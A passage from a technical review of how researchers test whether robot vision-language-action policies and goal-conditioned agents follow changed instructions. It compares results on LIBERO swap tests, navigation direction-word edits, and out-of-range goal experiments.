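| π0.5 | 10.2 / 5.8 | 56.6 / 31.6 | 68.2 / 55.0 | 71.6 / 56.6 |
| π0 | 3.4 / – | 26.8 / – | 28.0 / – | 15.6 / – |
| X-VLA | – / 10.0 | – / 60.0 | – / 48.0 | – / 28.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | – / 0.0 | – / 70.0 | – / – | – / 67.0 |

Every model does worst on LIBERO-Goal. In the other suites, where the scene can reveal the task, most models still complete many tasks without an instruction.

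A high score after deleting the instruction shows that the scene was enough for the policy to choose the right task, but not that the policy ignores instructions when it gets them. An empty instruction doesn't conflict with what the scene suggests, so a robot that does the usual task without an instruction might still do a different one when asked.

A low score is harder to interpret, because every demonstration in LIBERO's training data comes with an instruction, which makes an empty one an unfamiliar input. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 450 million parameters, succeeded in 89.2% of runs on LIBERO-Object with the right instruction and in none of 500 without one. OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction on the same suite. In a smaller test, SmolVLA succeeded in 11 of 12 runs with the right instruction and failed all 12 with an empty, one-token or irrelevant one. This could mean that SmolVLA depends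 on what its instructions say, or that any unfamiliar text makes it fail. Another version of SmolVLA, trained for the MetaWorld benchmark, succeeded in 82% of runs on the easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one, so the architecture can work when the text is missing.

### Wrong objects and garbled instructions

Grant and colleagues also replaced the name of the target object with another. They measured success with the simulator's built-in criterion, which presumably still checked the original task. A high success rate therefore means that the robot persisted with the original goal instead of following the changed instruction.

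On LIBERO-Object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60% to 90% of runs when the instruction named the wrong object, and GR00T N1.5 did so in 50%. On LIBERO-Goal, the figures were 4% to 10% for X-VLA and 0% for GR00T. Both models completed the original task much less often when training had paired the scene with ten goals rather than one. The LIBERO-Goal figures alone show only that the models are sensitive to the change of goal, since they don't show what the robot did instead.

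π0.5 behaved in a similar way when it received another task's complete instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial it still completed the original task in 64.7% of 34 runs, compared with none of the 236 on LIBERO-Goal. Some of this persistence may be excusable. An instruction from another LIBERO-Spatial task can describe a bowl in a place where this scene has no bowl, and a robot can't obey a request like that. The same caveat applies to a wrong-object instruction if the object isn't on the table.

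Grant and colleagues argue that π0.5 does not use the object's name to decide where to go. They changed the name and found no significant effect on the gripper's final position (p = 0.97 over 180 runs on LIBERO-Goal, and p = 0.25 over 220 runs on LIBERO-Object). But the final position is a poor measure of which object the robot chose. Every LIBERO-Object task ends at the basket, so even a robot that always picked up the named object would finish in the same place. The gripper's position at the first grasp would be a better measure.

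Garbled instructions remove the goal while keeping some text in the input. Grant and colleagues replaced each instruction with function words, matching the original number of tokens. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 then completed the intended task in 12 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the true instruction. X-VLA's successes fell from 86 of 90 to 2, and GR00T's from 91 of 100 to 3. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 6 of 30 runs, twice the 1/k bound, and all six successes came from two of the ten tasks. With three runs per task, this may mean little. One default movement may also have satisfied both goals, or the filler's length may have identified the task, since it matched the original's.

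These results seem to conflict with *LIBERO-PRO*, which found that a policy's path stayed nearly unchanged when the instruction was replaced with nonsense, or when the target object was moved, removed or replaced. A policy can't behave this way on every LIBERO-Goal task, because a nonsense instruction doesn't tell it which of the ten paths to repeat. The result makes sense for tasks that the policy can identify from the scene, or for whichever task it performs by default.

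A small edit can also leave the policy's behavior unchanged because the instruction still resembles a familiar one. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" before the task instruction, π0.5 did the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. This shows that π0.5 hasn't learned what "do not" means. It is little evidence about whether the policy follows the goals it knows, because LIBERO's training instructions contain no prohibitions.

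### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies sometimes report very different scores for the same model and the same deletion. π0.5 scored 56.6% on LIBERO-Object in one study and 31.6% in the other, and OpenVLA-OFT scored 83.2% and 58.0% on LIBERO-Spatial.

One possible reason is the choice of starting states. In their large π0.5 runs, Grant and colleagues started each task 50 times from a single fixed layout, so the 500 runs per suite covered only ten layouts. If a policy always succeeded from some layouts and always failed from others, 500 runs would carry no more information than ten. For a success rate near 30%, the standard error would then be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, instead of 2 points for 500 independent runs. π0.5 samples its actions, so the actual standard error lies somewhere between the two. A gap of 25 points is therefore less surprising than it would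 be with 500 independent runs.

Fixed layouts probably aren't the whole explanation. In a separate batch of 50 runs, with five seeds for each task, Grant and colleagues got 22% on LIBERO-Object, even further from Fang and colleagues' figure. Their π0.5 also did worse on this suite with normal instructions (91.0% against 98.2%), so the weights or surrounding software may differ. There are also several ways to delete an instruction, such as passing an empty string or dropping the language tokens, and a policy that saw neither in training could react differently to each.

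The two studies' results differ mostly on suites where the scene reveals the task. On LIBERO-Goal, their scores for each model differ by at most five points, because the 1/k bound keeps both scores low.

### Direction words

Researchers tried similar edits on other systems before LIBERO became the usual testbed, and the results help explain when a swap is a fair test. Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) used Language-Table, a simulator in which a robot pushes coloured blocks around a board, in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*. They drew 250 test instances for each of three random seeds and edited the instructions in two ways. One edit swapped the block to be moved with the block it should move towards. The other reversed the direction, so that "upper left" became "lower right".

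They scored each run against the new request, using a success rate that penalises needlessly long paths. Exchanging the blocks had little effect on the score, but reversing the direction brought it clearly below the policy's average. In the example they describe, the policy kept pushing a block to the right after they changed the direction in the instruction to left. So the policy seems to have used block names more reliably than direction words.

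Anwar and colleagues didn't put the blocks back between runs, to save work. In their standard evaluation, the blocks travelled a total of 281 metres over 250 resets. Without resets, a run with a reversed instruction started from wherever the previous run had left the blocks, so the comparison changed the starting position as well as the goal. Some of the lower score may reflect harder starting positions, though that wouldn't explain why a robot pushes the wrong way.

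A navigation study from the year before found a policy that hardly reacted to direction words. In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) tested three models that follow written directions, such as "walk down the hallway and turn left at the piano", through photographed buildings. They swapped every "left" and "right" in the directions, and in a separate test hid both words. A run counted as a success if the model stopped within three metres of the intended destination. The models knew the vocabulary from training but had not seen the buildings before.

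| Success rate (%) | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 55.90 | 66.45 | 62.75 |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.56 | 65.82 | 54.66 |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 56.07 | 66.03 | 46.70 |
| All nouns hidden | 43.68 | 49.94 | 43.93 |

The first two models rank up to 30 complete candidate routes and choose the one that best matches the instruction. The third picks one step at a time, based only on its immediate surroundings. Swapping the direction words lowered its performance by 16 points, twice as much as hiding them did, which is good evidence that it follows those words.

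Hahn and colleagues conclude that the path-ranking models seem to ignore directions and match nouns to objects along the route. They explain that this works because the buildings contain distinctive objects, and a model that is given the whole route in advance can check whether the route passes a piano, for example, without knowing which way to turn.

That explanation makes the exchange a weak test of whether a model follows instructions. The direction word is redundant if the other words and the candidate routes already determine the answer. After the exchange, the instruction often contradicts itself, for example by saying to turn right at a piano that stands on the left. A person might well assume the writer mixed up the words and walk to the piano anyway. The score is also based on the original destination, so it can't show whether a model went somewhere else because it followed the new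 words. A fair test would offer two routes that pass the same landmarks and differ only in a turn.

By contrast, when a Language-Table instruction says only to push a block to the right, it names no landmark from which the robot could infer the direction. Replacing "right" with "left" therefore changes the goal without contradicting the rest of the sentence, and a robot that still pushes right has failed to follow the instruction. Before running the test, a tester can check whether a word is redundant by hiding it and asking whether a person could still work out what to do.

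The path-ranking model VLN-BERT became somewhat more responsive to swaps after Hahn and colleagues trained it to reject routes with their steps in the wrong order and to predict hidden spatial words. Its success rate without swaps rose to 60.62%, and swapping "left" and "right" now lowered that rate by 3.19 points.

Partial credit can hide a failure to follow a changed goal, too. Anwar and colleagues also tested a physical robot in a mock studio apartment, in five furniture layouts with three runs of each instruction. Each instruction named two places to visit, and one edit changed only the second. The robot did well on these edited instructions, but a robot that ignored the change could still have scored 50% by reaching the first place.

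### Asking for a particular score

For an agent whose goal is a target return, the test produces a curve. The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recorded episodes in which each step is labeled with the reward still to come. A tester enters the total reward wanted, and the program subtracts each reward the agent earns. If the tester enters 50 points and the agent has scored 20, the target is now 30.

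The tester restarts the game with different target returns and plots the return obtained against the return requested. An agent that ignores the target produces a flat line. Any reliable slope shows that the agent is sensitive to the target, and an agent that achieves exactly the requested return produces a line at 45 degrees. A swap between two target returns is familiar if the training recordings include both returns from that kind of start.

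In their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues ran this test on Atari games and simulated walking robots. Requested and obtained returns were strongly correlated on every task they tried, and matched almost exactly on some, including Pong. They also tried novel swaps, requesting higher returns than the best recorded episode had earned, and in a few games, such as Seaquest, the agent exceeded that record.

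*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) later reported, however, that the target return has little influence on the original model's actions, because the model's attention mechanism gives the return very little weight compared with states and past actions. The obtained return could therefore be far from the requested one. The paper's proposed architecture, which processes the return separately, reduced this gap.

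The two findings can be reconciled because correlation doesn't measure how much the agent's score changes when the requested score changes. Suppose a tester requests 20, 40, 60 and 80 points and gets 50, 55, 60 and 65. The correlation is perfect, but each extra 20 points requested adds only 5. A tester should report the slope and the average error as well as the correlation.

Training can also make the target return redundant, just as the instruction is redundant in a kitchen with only one task. If a recording comes from a poor player, the model can predict from the earlier moves that the next one will probably be poor, without using the return. The return is most informative at the start of an episode, when there is no history. A policy could therefore respond to the target in its first few moves and then mostly continue in the same style.

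### What a pass establishes

A policy that passes the swap test on LIBERO-Goal has used its instruction to choose among ten behaviours it learned in training. This choice takes about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), which the policy can get from anything that distinguishes the ten training sentences, without linking the word "bowl" to the object. The numbers 1 to 10 would have worked equally well as goal inputs.

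In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues tested how well a robot can perform when given only a number. They compared LIBERO's starting positions with the regions specified in its task files. In LIBERO-Object, the target should start anywhere within a 5 by 5 cm square, but in six of the ten tasks it starts at the same point every time, to the limit of the computer's precision. Across all ten tasks, the targets start in only two places on the table, with five tasks using each place. Starting positions do vary in the other three suites.

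They then built a simple pick-and-place controller that used no camera and no instruction. It used the task's number to look up the average positions of the target and the basket, then moved to them. On the one task they tested, it succeeded in 25 of 30 runs. When they placed the target at random within the specified square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. When they gave it the target's true position, it succeeded in all 30, so the new placements were not too difficult to reach.

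A task number and a table of positions were therefore enough to do well on that task, without any ability to recognise or find the object. Allada and colleagues don't show that any trained VLA works this way, and the results for a learned controller they also tested were inconclusive (19 of 30 before the change and 13 of 30 after).

The same doubt applies less strongly to LIBERO-Goal, because its objects move a little. The starting positions of each object that distinguishes its tasks fit within a circle whose radius averages 1.5 cm and is at most 2.5 cm in any task. Allada and colleagues shifted the controller's grasp point on two LIBERO-Object tasks. The controller succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with no shift, 9 of 20 with a 2 cm shift, and none with a 4 cm shift. A table of ten fixed positions might therefore be enough to succeed in a fair share of LIBERO-Goal runs, but probably not 98%. A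 policy that passes must make at least small visual corrections, or have a grasp that tolerates larger position errors than this controller's.

Larger shifts show how small those corrections can be. *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects in LIBERO-Goal to new places and kept the instructions the same. OpenVLA and π0 follow nearly all of these instructions in the usual layout but failed every time in the new one. π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs overall, and it almost always succeeded on some tasks and never on others.

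## Swaps to goals never trained in that scene

A recombined swap is harder than choosing among the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, because no demonstrator ever carried out the new goal in that scene.

LIBERO-Object makes such swaps easy to set up. Each scene contains six grocery items, but the training instruction for that scene always names the same one. A tester can put the robot in the scene used to train the ketchup task and ask for the milk, which is also on the table. The policy has seen the whole milk instruction in training, but only in a different scene.

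### Asking for another item on the table

Jiang and colleagues ran this swap on π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. In each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes, they asked for each of the five other items in turn, giving 50 pairs of scene and new goal. They also tested π0.5 and GR00T in six real scenes with six objects each. The alternatives were always visible and within reach. In the table below, an attempt is a committed approach to an object or an effort to handle it, and all figures are percentages of trials.

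| Setting | Policy | Attempts new item | Completes new task | Attempts original item | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

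The robots went to the original item in 80.8% to 98.3% of trials, and they mostly finished the original task instead of the one requested.

The same study also tested instructions in which random nouns replaced the objects. LingBot-VA completed the original LIBERO-Object task in 83.4% of these runs and in 84.4% of runs when asked for another item on the table, so the name of a real alternative affected it about as much as a random noun did. π0.5 completed the original task in 96.6% of runs with random nouns but only 69.5% when the instruction named another item. The new name clearly interfered with the old task, yet only 11.5% of runs ended with the newly named item in the basket.

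When π0.5 did go for the new item in simulation, it finished 88% of its attempts, compared with 80% for the original item. It seems to have had more trouble choosing the new item than moving it, although it may have chosen new items mostly where they were easy to pick up. On the real robot, it finished only about half of its attempts at new items, compared with 92% for original ones.

OpenVLA-OFT is a more extreme case. In *Ground, Guide, Act*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it 50 times with changed LIBERO-Object instructions and 50 times with an empty instruction. It never lifted the newly requested item, and it lifted the original in 94.0% of runs. In 96.0% of the pairs, it lifted the same object first with both instructions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test in which the policy reached for the original fruit in all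 ten episodes after the instruction named a different one. Ten episodes are enough to rule out a policy that usually follows the new instruction, but not one that follows it a quarter of the time.

### Touching the target and completing the task

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of new instructions for existing LIBERO scenes. Three of its suites use known objects:

- **CF-Spatial** has 15 tasks, which ask for objects that were only part of the background in LIBERO-Spatial.
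- **CF-Object** has 10 tasks, which ask for a different object from the one that training paired with the scene.
- **CF-Long** has 10 tasks with several stages and new targets.

Each task was run 50 times with the released LIBERO versions of OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs in which the gripper touched the object, then the percentage in which the robot completed the task.

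| Policy | Scored against | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | New goal | 6.8 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Original goal | 84.7 / 80.7 | 99.6 / 97.6 | 62.9 / 54.4 |
| π0 | New goal | 70.9 / 34.4 | 6.0 / 0.0 | 20.4 / 1.1 |
| π0 | Original goal | 37.1 / 19.1 | 59.4 / 45.0 | 83.1 / 63.1 |
| π0.5 | New goal | 39.3 / 24.4 | 11.4 / 5.8 | 51.6 / 15.8 |
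| π0.5 | Original goal | 61.3 / 56.9 | 68.8 / 66.8 | 58.4 / 50.4 |

On CF-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both fail at most of the new tasks, but for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT persists with the original task. It touched the new target in 6.8% of runs and the original target in 84.7%, and it completed the original task in 80.7%. On LIBERO-Spatial with no instruction, it completed 83.2% of the original tasks, so a new instruction had much the same effect as none. Some of the 6.8% may be accidental, since Fang and colleagues don't report how often the gripper touches those objects under the original instruction.

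π0 touched the new target in 70.9% of runs but completed the new task in only 34.4%. Its two contact rates add up to 108%, so it touched both objects in at least 8% of runs. That complicates the reading a little, because a robot could touch the new target and then go back to its usual task. But π0 completed the original task in only 19.1% of runs. Even if it had touched the new target first in every one of those, that would leave 17.4% of runs in which it touched the new target and completed neither task. A good part of π0's trouble is therefore failed execution. This is not surprising if the target was only scenery in training, because the policy may have had little practice at gripping it.

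On CF-Object, π0 touched the new target in just 6.0% of runs and never completed the task, so the results don't show that π0 generally follows new goals while OpenVLA-OFT ignores them. Results for X-VLA, which Fang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, also vary a lot between suites. On CF-Long it completed 47.6% of the new tasks and 9.1% of the original ones, but on CF-Object it completed none of the new tasks and 50.2% of the original ones.

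π0's results on LIBERO-Object scenes also show how an instruction can matter without selecting the object. With no instruction, π0 completed the original task in 26.8% of runs. When asked for a different object, it completed the original task in 45.0%. The wrong request made it better at the old task than no request did. One explanation is that a normal sentence gets the picking and placing started, while the scene determines which object the robot picks.

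Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, after fine-tuning it on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative, so the swapped goals were not entirely new. Brand names redirected the policy far better than position words did. With three drink cans on the table and training mostly on the Coke, the robot went for the Sprite in all ten runs when asked for it, and for the Fanta in nine of ten. With three identical cups and training mostly on the middle one, it still took the middle cup in eight of ten runs when asked for the left one, and in seven of ten when asked for the right one.

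Persistence can also begin partway through a task. Fang and colleagues trained the robot to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, then asked for the apple alone. The robot often put the apple on the tray and then added the banana. A tester who stopped the run as soon as the apple reached the tray would have concluded that the robot had followed the instruction.

### Changing one part of the goal at a time

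Hou and Zhao identified other tasks the robot could do in existing LIBERO scenes. They checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp each new object and reach each new destination, and that the software could detect success. This left 59 alternative tasks, which they ran 20 times each. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the 40 original tasks and in 21.4% on the alternatives. Its success rate on the alternatives depends heavily on which part of the instruction changed.

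| What the new instruction changes | Tasks | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The object to move | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| The destination | 13 | 0 of 260 |
| Which of two similar objects to move | 5 | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
| The action, to opening a drawer | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

Success rates varied widely between the tasks in these averages. Nine of the eleven successes with similar objects came from one task. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 65% of runs, the top one in 30% and the bottom one in none. It moved the new object in 37.7% of runs in LIBERO-Object scenes, but succeeded in only 1.9% when asked for a ramekin or cookies instead of the bowl in LIBERO-Spatial scenes. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot learns only to pick up a bowl, so these requests may require a grip it has never learned.

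Lack of skill is a less convincing explanation for the destination results. Twelve of the 13 tasks were in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, where the robot had to take its object to a different place, such as the stove or the cabinet. π0.5 had learned a similar movement in another scene, since its LIBERO-Goal training included putting a bowl on the cabinet. None of the 260 runs succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below about 1.2% if we treat the runs as independent.

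But Hou and Zhao scored only success at the new task, so we can't tell from their result alone whether the robot carried the bowl to its usual place or dropped it on the way to the new one. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that π0.5 followed the original placement in all 30 LIBERO-Spatial runs with a changed destination.

In Hou and Zhao's study, π0.5 completed every run of the original LIBERO-Object tasks. A goal-blind policy with that record would always move the original item first, so it should almost never achieve a different goal. π0.5 achieved a different goal in 166 of 440 runs. Unless it often went back for a second item after putting the first in the basket, it must have used the instruction to choose which item to move.

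This 37.7% is much higher than the other studies' results in LIBERO-Object scenes, where π0.5 completed the new task in 11.5% of Jiang and colleagues' trials and 5.8% of Fang and colleagues' trials. The choice of tasks probably explains much of the gap, since success on Hou and Zhao's object changes ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks.

A fault in the test software can also make a policy that follows instructions appear to keep pursuing the original goal. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that the released code for LIBERO-PRO read the instruction from the name of the task file. In tests of changed tasks, the policy therefore received the original instruction while the simulator scored it on the changed task, so even a policy that followed instructions perfectly would have failed. With the correct instruction, π0.5 scored 11.0% on the changed LIBERO-Object tasks and 53.0% on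 the changed LIBERO-Spatial tasks. A scripted controller that knew the true positions completed 90 of the 100 LIBERO-Object runs, so most of them were feasible. Swap tests should log the exact text that reaches the policy.

### When the robot does a third task

If policies simply neglected their instructions, they would keep doing the original task. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* found that they often do something else. The researchers made 381 recordings of π0.5 after changing the instruction, the scene or both. A human annotator compared each recording with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks from training. These are the results for four kinds of instruction change on LIBERO-Goal, counting near-correct runs as following the new goal:

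| What changed | Runs | Original task | Another trained task | New goal | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Destination | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Two or more of these | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |

In 21 of the 30 runs where two or more parts of the instruction changed, the robot carried out a familiar task that was neither the original task nor the one requested.

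π0.5 did not behave as a goal-blind policy would after the swap. It completed 96.4% of its LIBERO-Goal runs with the original instructions, so if it were goal-blind, it would have done something other than the original task in about one of the 30 swapped runs, but it did so in 23. A tester who scored only the original and new goals would have recorded seven cases of persistence, no successes and 23 unexplained failures.

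We already knew that π0.5 uses its instruction on LIBERO-Goal. The new information is what it does with an instruction that it has never seen. The researchers propose that it uses the instruction to look up a familiar behavior. In an idealised version, the policy finds the training instruction ℓ_j most similar to the new instruction ℓ,

k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j)),

and then carries out the task that went with it. Here f turns an instruction into a list of numbers, and d measures the distance between two such lists. Suppose training covered "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the mug on the shelf". If we ask this policy to put the bowl on the shelf, it will do one of its two old tasks, depending on which sentence is closer.

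The wording of the instructions gives this account some support. For 45 runs in which the robot did another trained task, the researchers ranked the ten training instructions by word overlap with the new one. The instruction for the task the robot carried out ranked first in 22 runs, compared with the four or five expected by chance. Word overlap alone does not explain the other 23.

Despite the lookup, the robot still uses vision to guide its reach rather than replaying a fixed movement. In nine runs, the researchers kept the instruction the same, swapped the requested object with another, and then moved that other object a further 10 cm. Every time, the robot adjusted its reach and picked up the moved object, even though it was not the one requested.

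Another possible explanation for the counts is that the policy follows only part of the instruction. Suppose the original task is to put the bowl on the plate, and the new instruction is to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. A robot that follows the new destination but keeps its usual object will put the bowl on the cabinet. That is another LIBERO-Goal task, so an annotator would label it as one. A tester could separate the two explanations by looking at runs in which the robot carries out a task that shares neither its object nor its destination with the new instruction.

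The labels seem reasonably reliable. A second annotator agreed with the first on the broad category in 83.8% of 117 recordings. For the LIBERO-Goal runs labeled as the original or another trained task, an automatic comparison with the training demonstrations agreed with the labels in 87 of 99 cases. GR00T N1.7 behaved similarly overall. Annotators judged that it followed familiar behavior in 73.2% of the 381 runs and the changed request in 13.6%.

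### Returning to the scene's place or the object's place

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the scene or the instruction selects the old behavior. They gave new requests in five pairs of LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. If the policy relies on the scene, the gripper should close where the original item stands. If the policy uses the instruction only to recall a location, the gripper should close where the requested item stood in that item's training scene, even if something else is there now. If the policy follows the instruction, the gripper should close on the requested item.

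OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the original item's place. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to the requested item's old place, so the instruction redirected them, but to the wrong spot.

This helps explain π0's results on CF-Object. π0 touched the new item in 6.0% of runs and the original in 59.4%, so it touched neither in at least 34.6% of runs. OpenVLA-OFT touched neither in at most 0.4%. A policy that reaches for the place where the milk used to be will often touch neither the milk nor the ketchup. It would also succeed whenever the milk is in its old place, which may be why Hou and Zhao's success rates vary so much from task to task.

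The two habits can also lead the robot to the same object. Allada and colleagues found that the targets of the ten LIBERO-Object tasks start in only two places, five in each. So in any scene, four of the nine other items were, when they were targets in training, exactly where the original item now stands. A robot asked for one of those four that went to its training location would reach for the original item, and the tester would record persistence.

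This could account for some of the 86.5% of trials in which Jiang and colleagues saw π0.5 go for the original item, but probably not all. If the new requests were spread evenly, the places would coincide in fewer than half of the trials. In the rest, a policy that looked up locations should often have gone to a third object or an empty spot, yet π0.5 went to either the original or the new item in 99.5% of all trials. One study measured first gripper closures and the other measured committed attempts, and they may have used different versions of π0.5, but neither difference obviously explains the conflict.

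### Policies that do switch objects

Some policies pass stricter tests than these. *ManipScope* (2026) runs every available instruction from the same starting state and counts the state as a success only if the robot follows all of them. With a red, a green and a blue block, a robot that picked blocks at random would pass one state in 27 on average, and one that ignored the instruction and always picked the same block would never pass. LingBot-VA passed all ten of its starting states, and π0.5 passed six of ten.

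That result is striking because LingBot-VA went for the original item in 96.3% of trials on LIBERO-Object. Its architecture evidently doesn't prevent it from following an instruction to a different object. But the other policies in *ManipScope* passed 4 of their 80 states with the coloured blocks, and in each of the other scenes all the policies together passed at most 5 of 100 states.

*InstructMove* (2026) also found that π0.5 can use a description to find a new target in an unchanged scene. The benchmark places several plausible objects in front of the robot, so only the instruction indicates which one to take. In the same test, when the instruction was empty, named an absent object or said only "object", the robot still reached for something in at least 99% of runs and lifted something in about 65%. Reaching for an object is therefore poor evidence that the robot has understood a request,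 unless the tester also checks which object it reached for.

### What persistence rules out and what it leaves open

The policies' persistence with the original task rules out a general breakdown. Even with unfamiliar combinations of scene and instruction, annotators saw coherent movement in all but 4% of the 381 π0.5 recordings. This persistence also confirms that LIBERO-Object scores don't measure instruction following, since OpenVLA-OFT completes the original task in 98.4% of runs when asked for it and in 97.6% when asked for something else.

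A policy that fails these swaps in one scene may still follow instructions in another. Fang and colleagues tested one set of OpenVLA-OFT weights, trained on all four LIBERO suites. The policy follows all ten instructions in the LIBERO-Goal scene, but in LIBERO-Object scenes it follows almost none of the new ones and persists with the original task. We would expect this if training taught the policy to use the instruction only where the scene did not already reveal the task.

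Persistence also does not show whether the policy can interpret the new goal. Jiang and colleagues used sentences from the training set, but "pick up the milk" always appeared with the milk scene in training, so the policy never needed to connect the word "milk" with the carton. It could have learned the word as a label for the whole scene, or ignored it. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested item from the activations of π0.5 and GR00T, which shows that the networks distinguish the words but not that they connect them with the objects on the table.

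A persistent run doesn't test the skill that the new goal requires either, since the robot never attempts that goal. In Hou and Zhao's 260 destination runs, π0.5 might have made the new placements easily if it had tried, or it might have missed every time. There is some evidence that habit keeps policies from using skills they have, because all three of Fang and colleagues' main policies did better at the new CF-Spatial goals once the original object was gone from the scene.

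## Swaps to goals outside the training range

A policy can follow every goal in its training data and still fail at a new one, because the training loss depends only on what it does for the goals in the data. Suppose a policy π follows all its training goals perfectly, and a second policy copies π for those goals but treats any other goal as "put the bowl on the plate". The two have the same training loss, and both pass every swap between training goals. Asked for a teapot, the second policy moves the bowl, as a policy that ignores its goal would. Whether training produces a policy more like π or more like the second one depends on the network, the algorithm and any pretraining.

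Theory offers little reassurance. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, proved an upper limit on how far an agent trained by imitation can fall short of an expert. One term in the limit is the distance between the training and test distributions of start-goal pairs,

d₁ = 2 sup_J |P_test(J) − P_train(J)|,

where J ranges over sets of such pairs. If no test pair occurs in training, d₁ takes its largest value, 2. With rewards of 0 or 1, the limit is then at least 4/(1 − γ)². But no agent can fall short of the expert by more than 1/(1 − γ), so in this case the theorem guarantees nothing.

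### A new region

Yang and colleagues began with a point that moves around a plane. The best policy is to head straight for the goal, and an agent that learned this rule could reach any position. The training trajectories and goals lay mostly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals covered the full circle and another of radius 20.

Plain behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, generalized well when trained on clean expert data. CQL+HER, a pessimistic method that assigns low values to actions missing from the data, stayed in the upper half when given a goal in the lower half. It had learned to avoid places that the data did not cover, but someone who saw only those runs might think it ignored its goal.

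The same paper introduced a benchmark of 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand, with positions as goals. Nine tasks use goals from the training range, and 17 involve goals or starting positions outside it. The table gives success rates in percent, first for familiar goals and then for novel ones. GOAT, the paper's method, imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that lead closer to the goal, and to start-goal pairs for which its value estimates disagree.

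| Task and change of goal | GOAT | Behaviour cloning | CQL+HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, right side to left | 100.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 30.4 | 100.0 / 94.5 |
| Reach, near to far | 100.0 / 97.6 | 85.3 / 37.9 | 100.0 / 88.0 |
| Push, right side to left | 95.9 / 69.3 | 78.9 / 25.6 | 83.3 / 46.2 |
| Pick up, low to high | 99.8 / 71.9 | 72.4 / 3.0 | 100.0 / 44.6 |
| Slide, near to far | 76.9 / 29.0 | 26.6 / 0.0 | 43.5 / 7.4 |
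| Average of all 9 and all 17 tasks | 90.3 / 67.9 | 59.5 / 21.7 | 68.7 / 46.5 |

These methods date from 2023, so their absolute scores matter less now than the comparisons between them. GOAT and behaviour cloning were trained on the same recordings of reaching for goals on the right. Both then reached more than 90% of goals on that side, but on the left GOAT reached 99% and behaviour cloning 30%. Because the training data was the same and didn't determine what a policy should do on the left, the difference came from the algorithm.

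Comparing tasks also helps show why a policy fails on far goals. A coordinate is as easy to read in the sliding task as in the reaching task, yet GOAT lost 2 points on far goals when reaching and 48 when sliding. To slide an object further, the robot has to hit it harder than it ever did in training, so the difficulty in sliding is probably executing the movement rather than reading the goal. The comparison is imperfect because each task had a separately trained policy.

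In the pushing task, training kept both the object and the goal on the right. When Yang and colleagues moved only the goal to the left, GOAT's success fell from 95.9% to 69.3%, a drop of 26.6 points. As a control, moving only the object's starting position to the left kept the goals familiar, but success still fell by 19.9 points, to 76.0%. This suggests that the policy had trouble with pushing on or towards the left side rather than with interpreting the goal.

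When the goal is a coordinate in a new region, interpreting it is often the smaller problem, but only if the network has learned a rule that extends beyond the data. Designers can build such a rule into the network. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Tangri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used networks for which rotating the state and the goal together rotates the action by the same angle, π(ρs, ρg) = ρπ(s, g). If such a policy can push an object north-east, it can also push it north-west, as long as the rest of the scene is rotated by the same angle.

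A rotation-based method and its ordinary counterpart were trained with goals in one quadrant of the workspace and tested on the whole workspace, in a pushing task and a pick-and-place task. Both did worse than when they were trained on the full workspace, but the rotation-based method generalized better and varied less between training runs. Tabletop tasks have only approximate rotational symmetry, which may explain part of that method's remaining drop in performance.

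The overall score from such a test includes familiar goals, because the training quadrant makes up a quarter of the workspace. If F is the success rate in that quadrant and N the rate elsewhere, the overall score is 0.25F + 0.75N. A policy with F = 95% and an overall score of 60% succeeds at only 48% of the novel goals. A policy that fails at every novel goal could still score 25%.

### A greater distance

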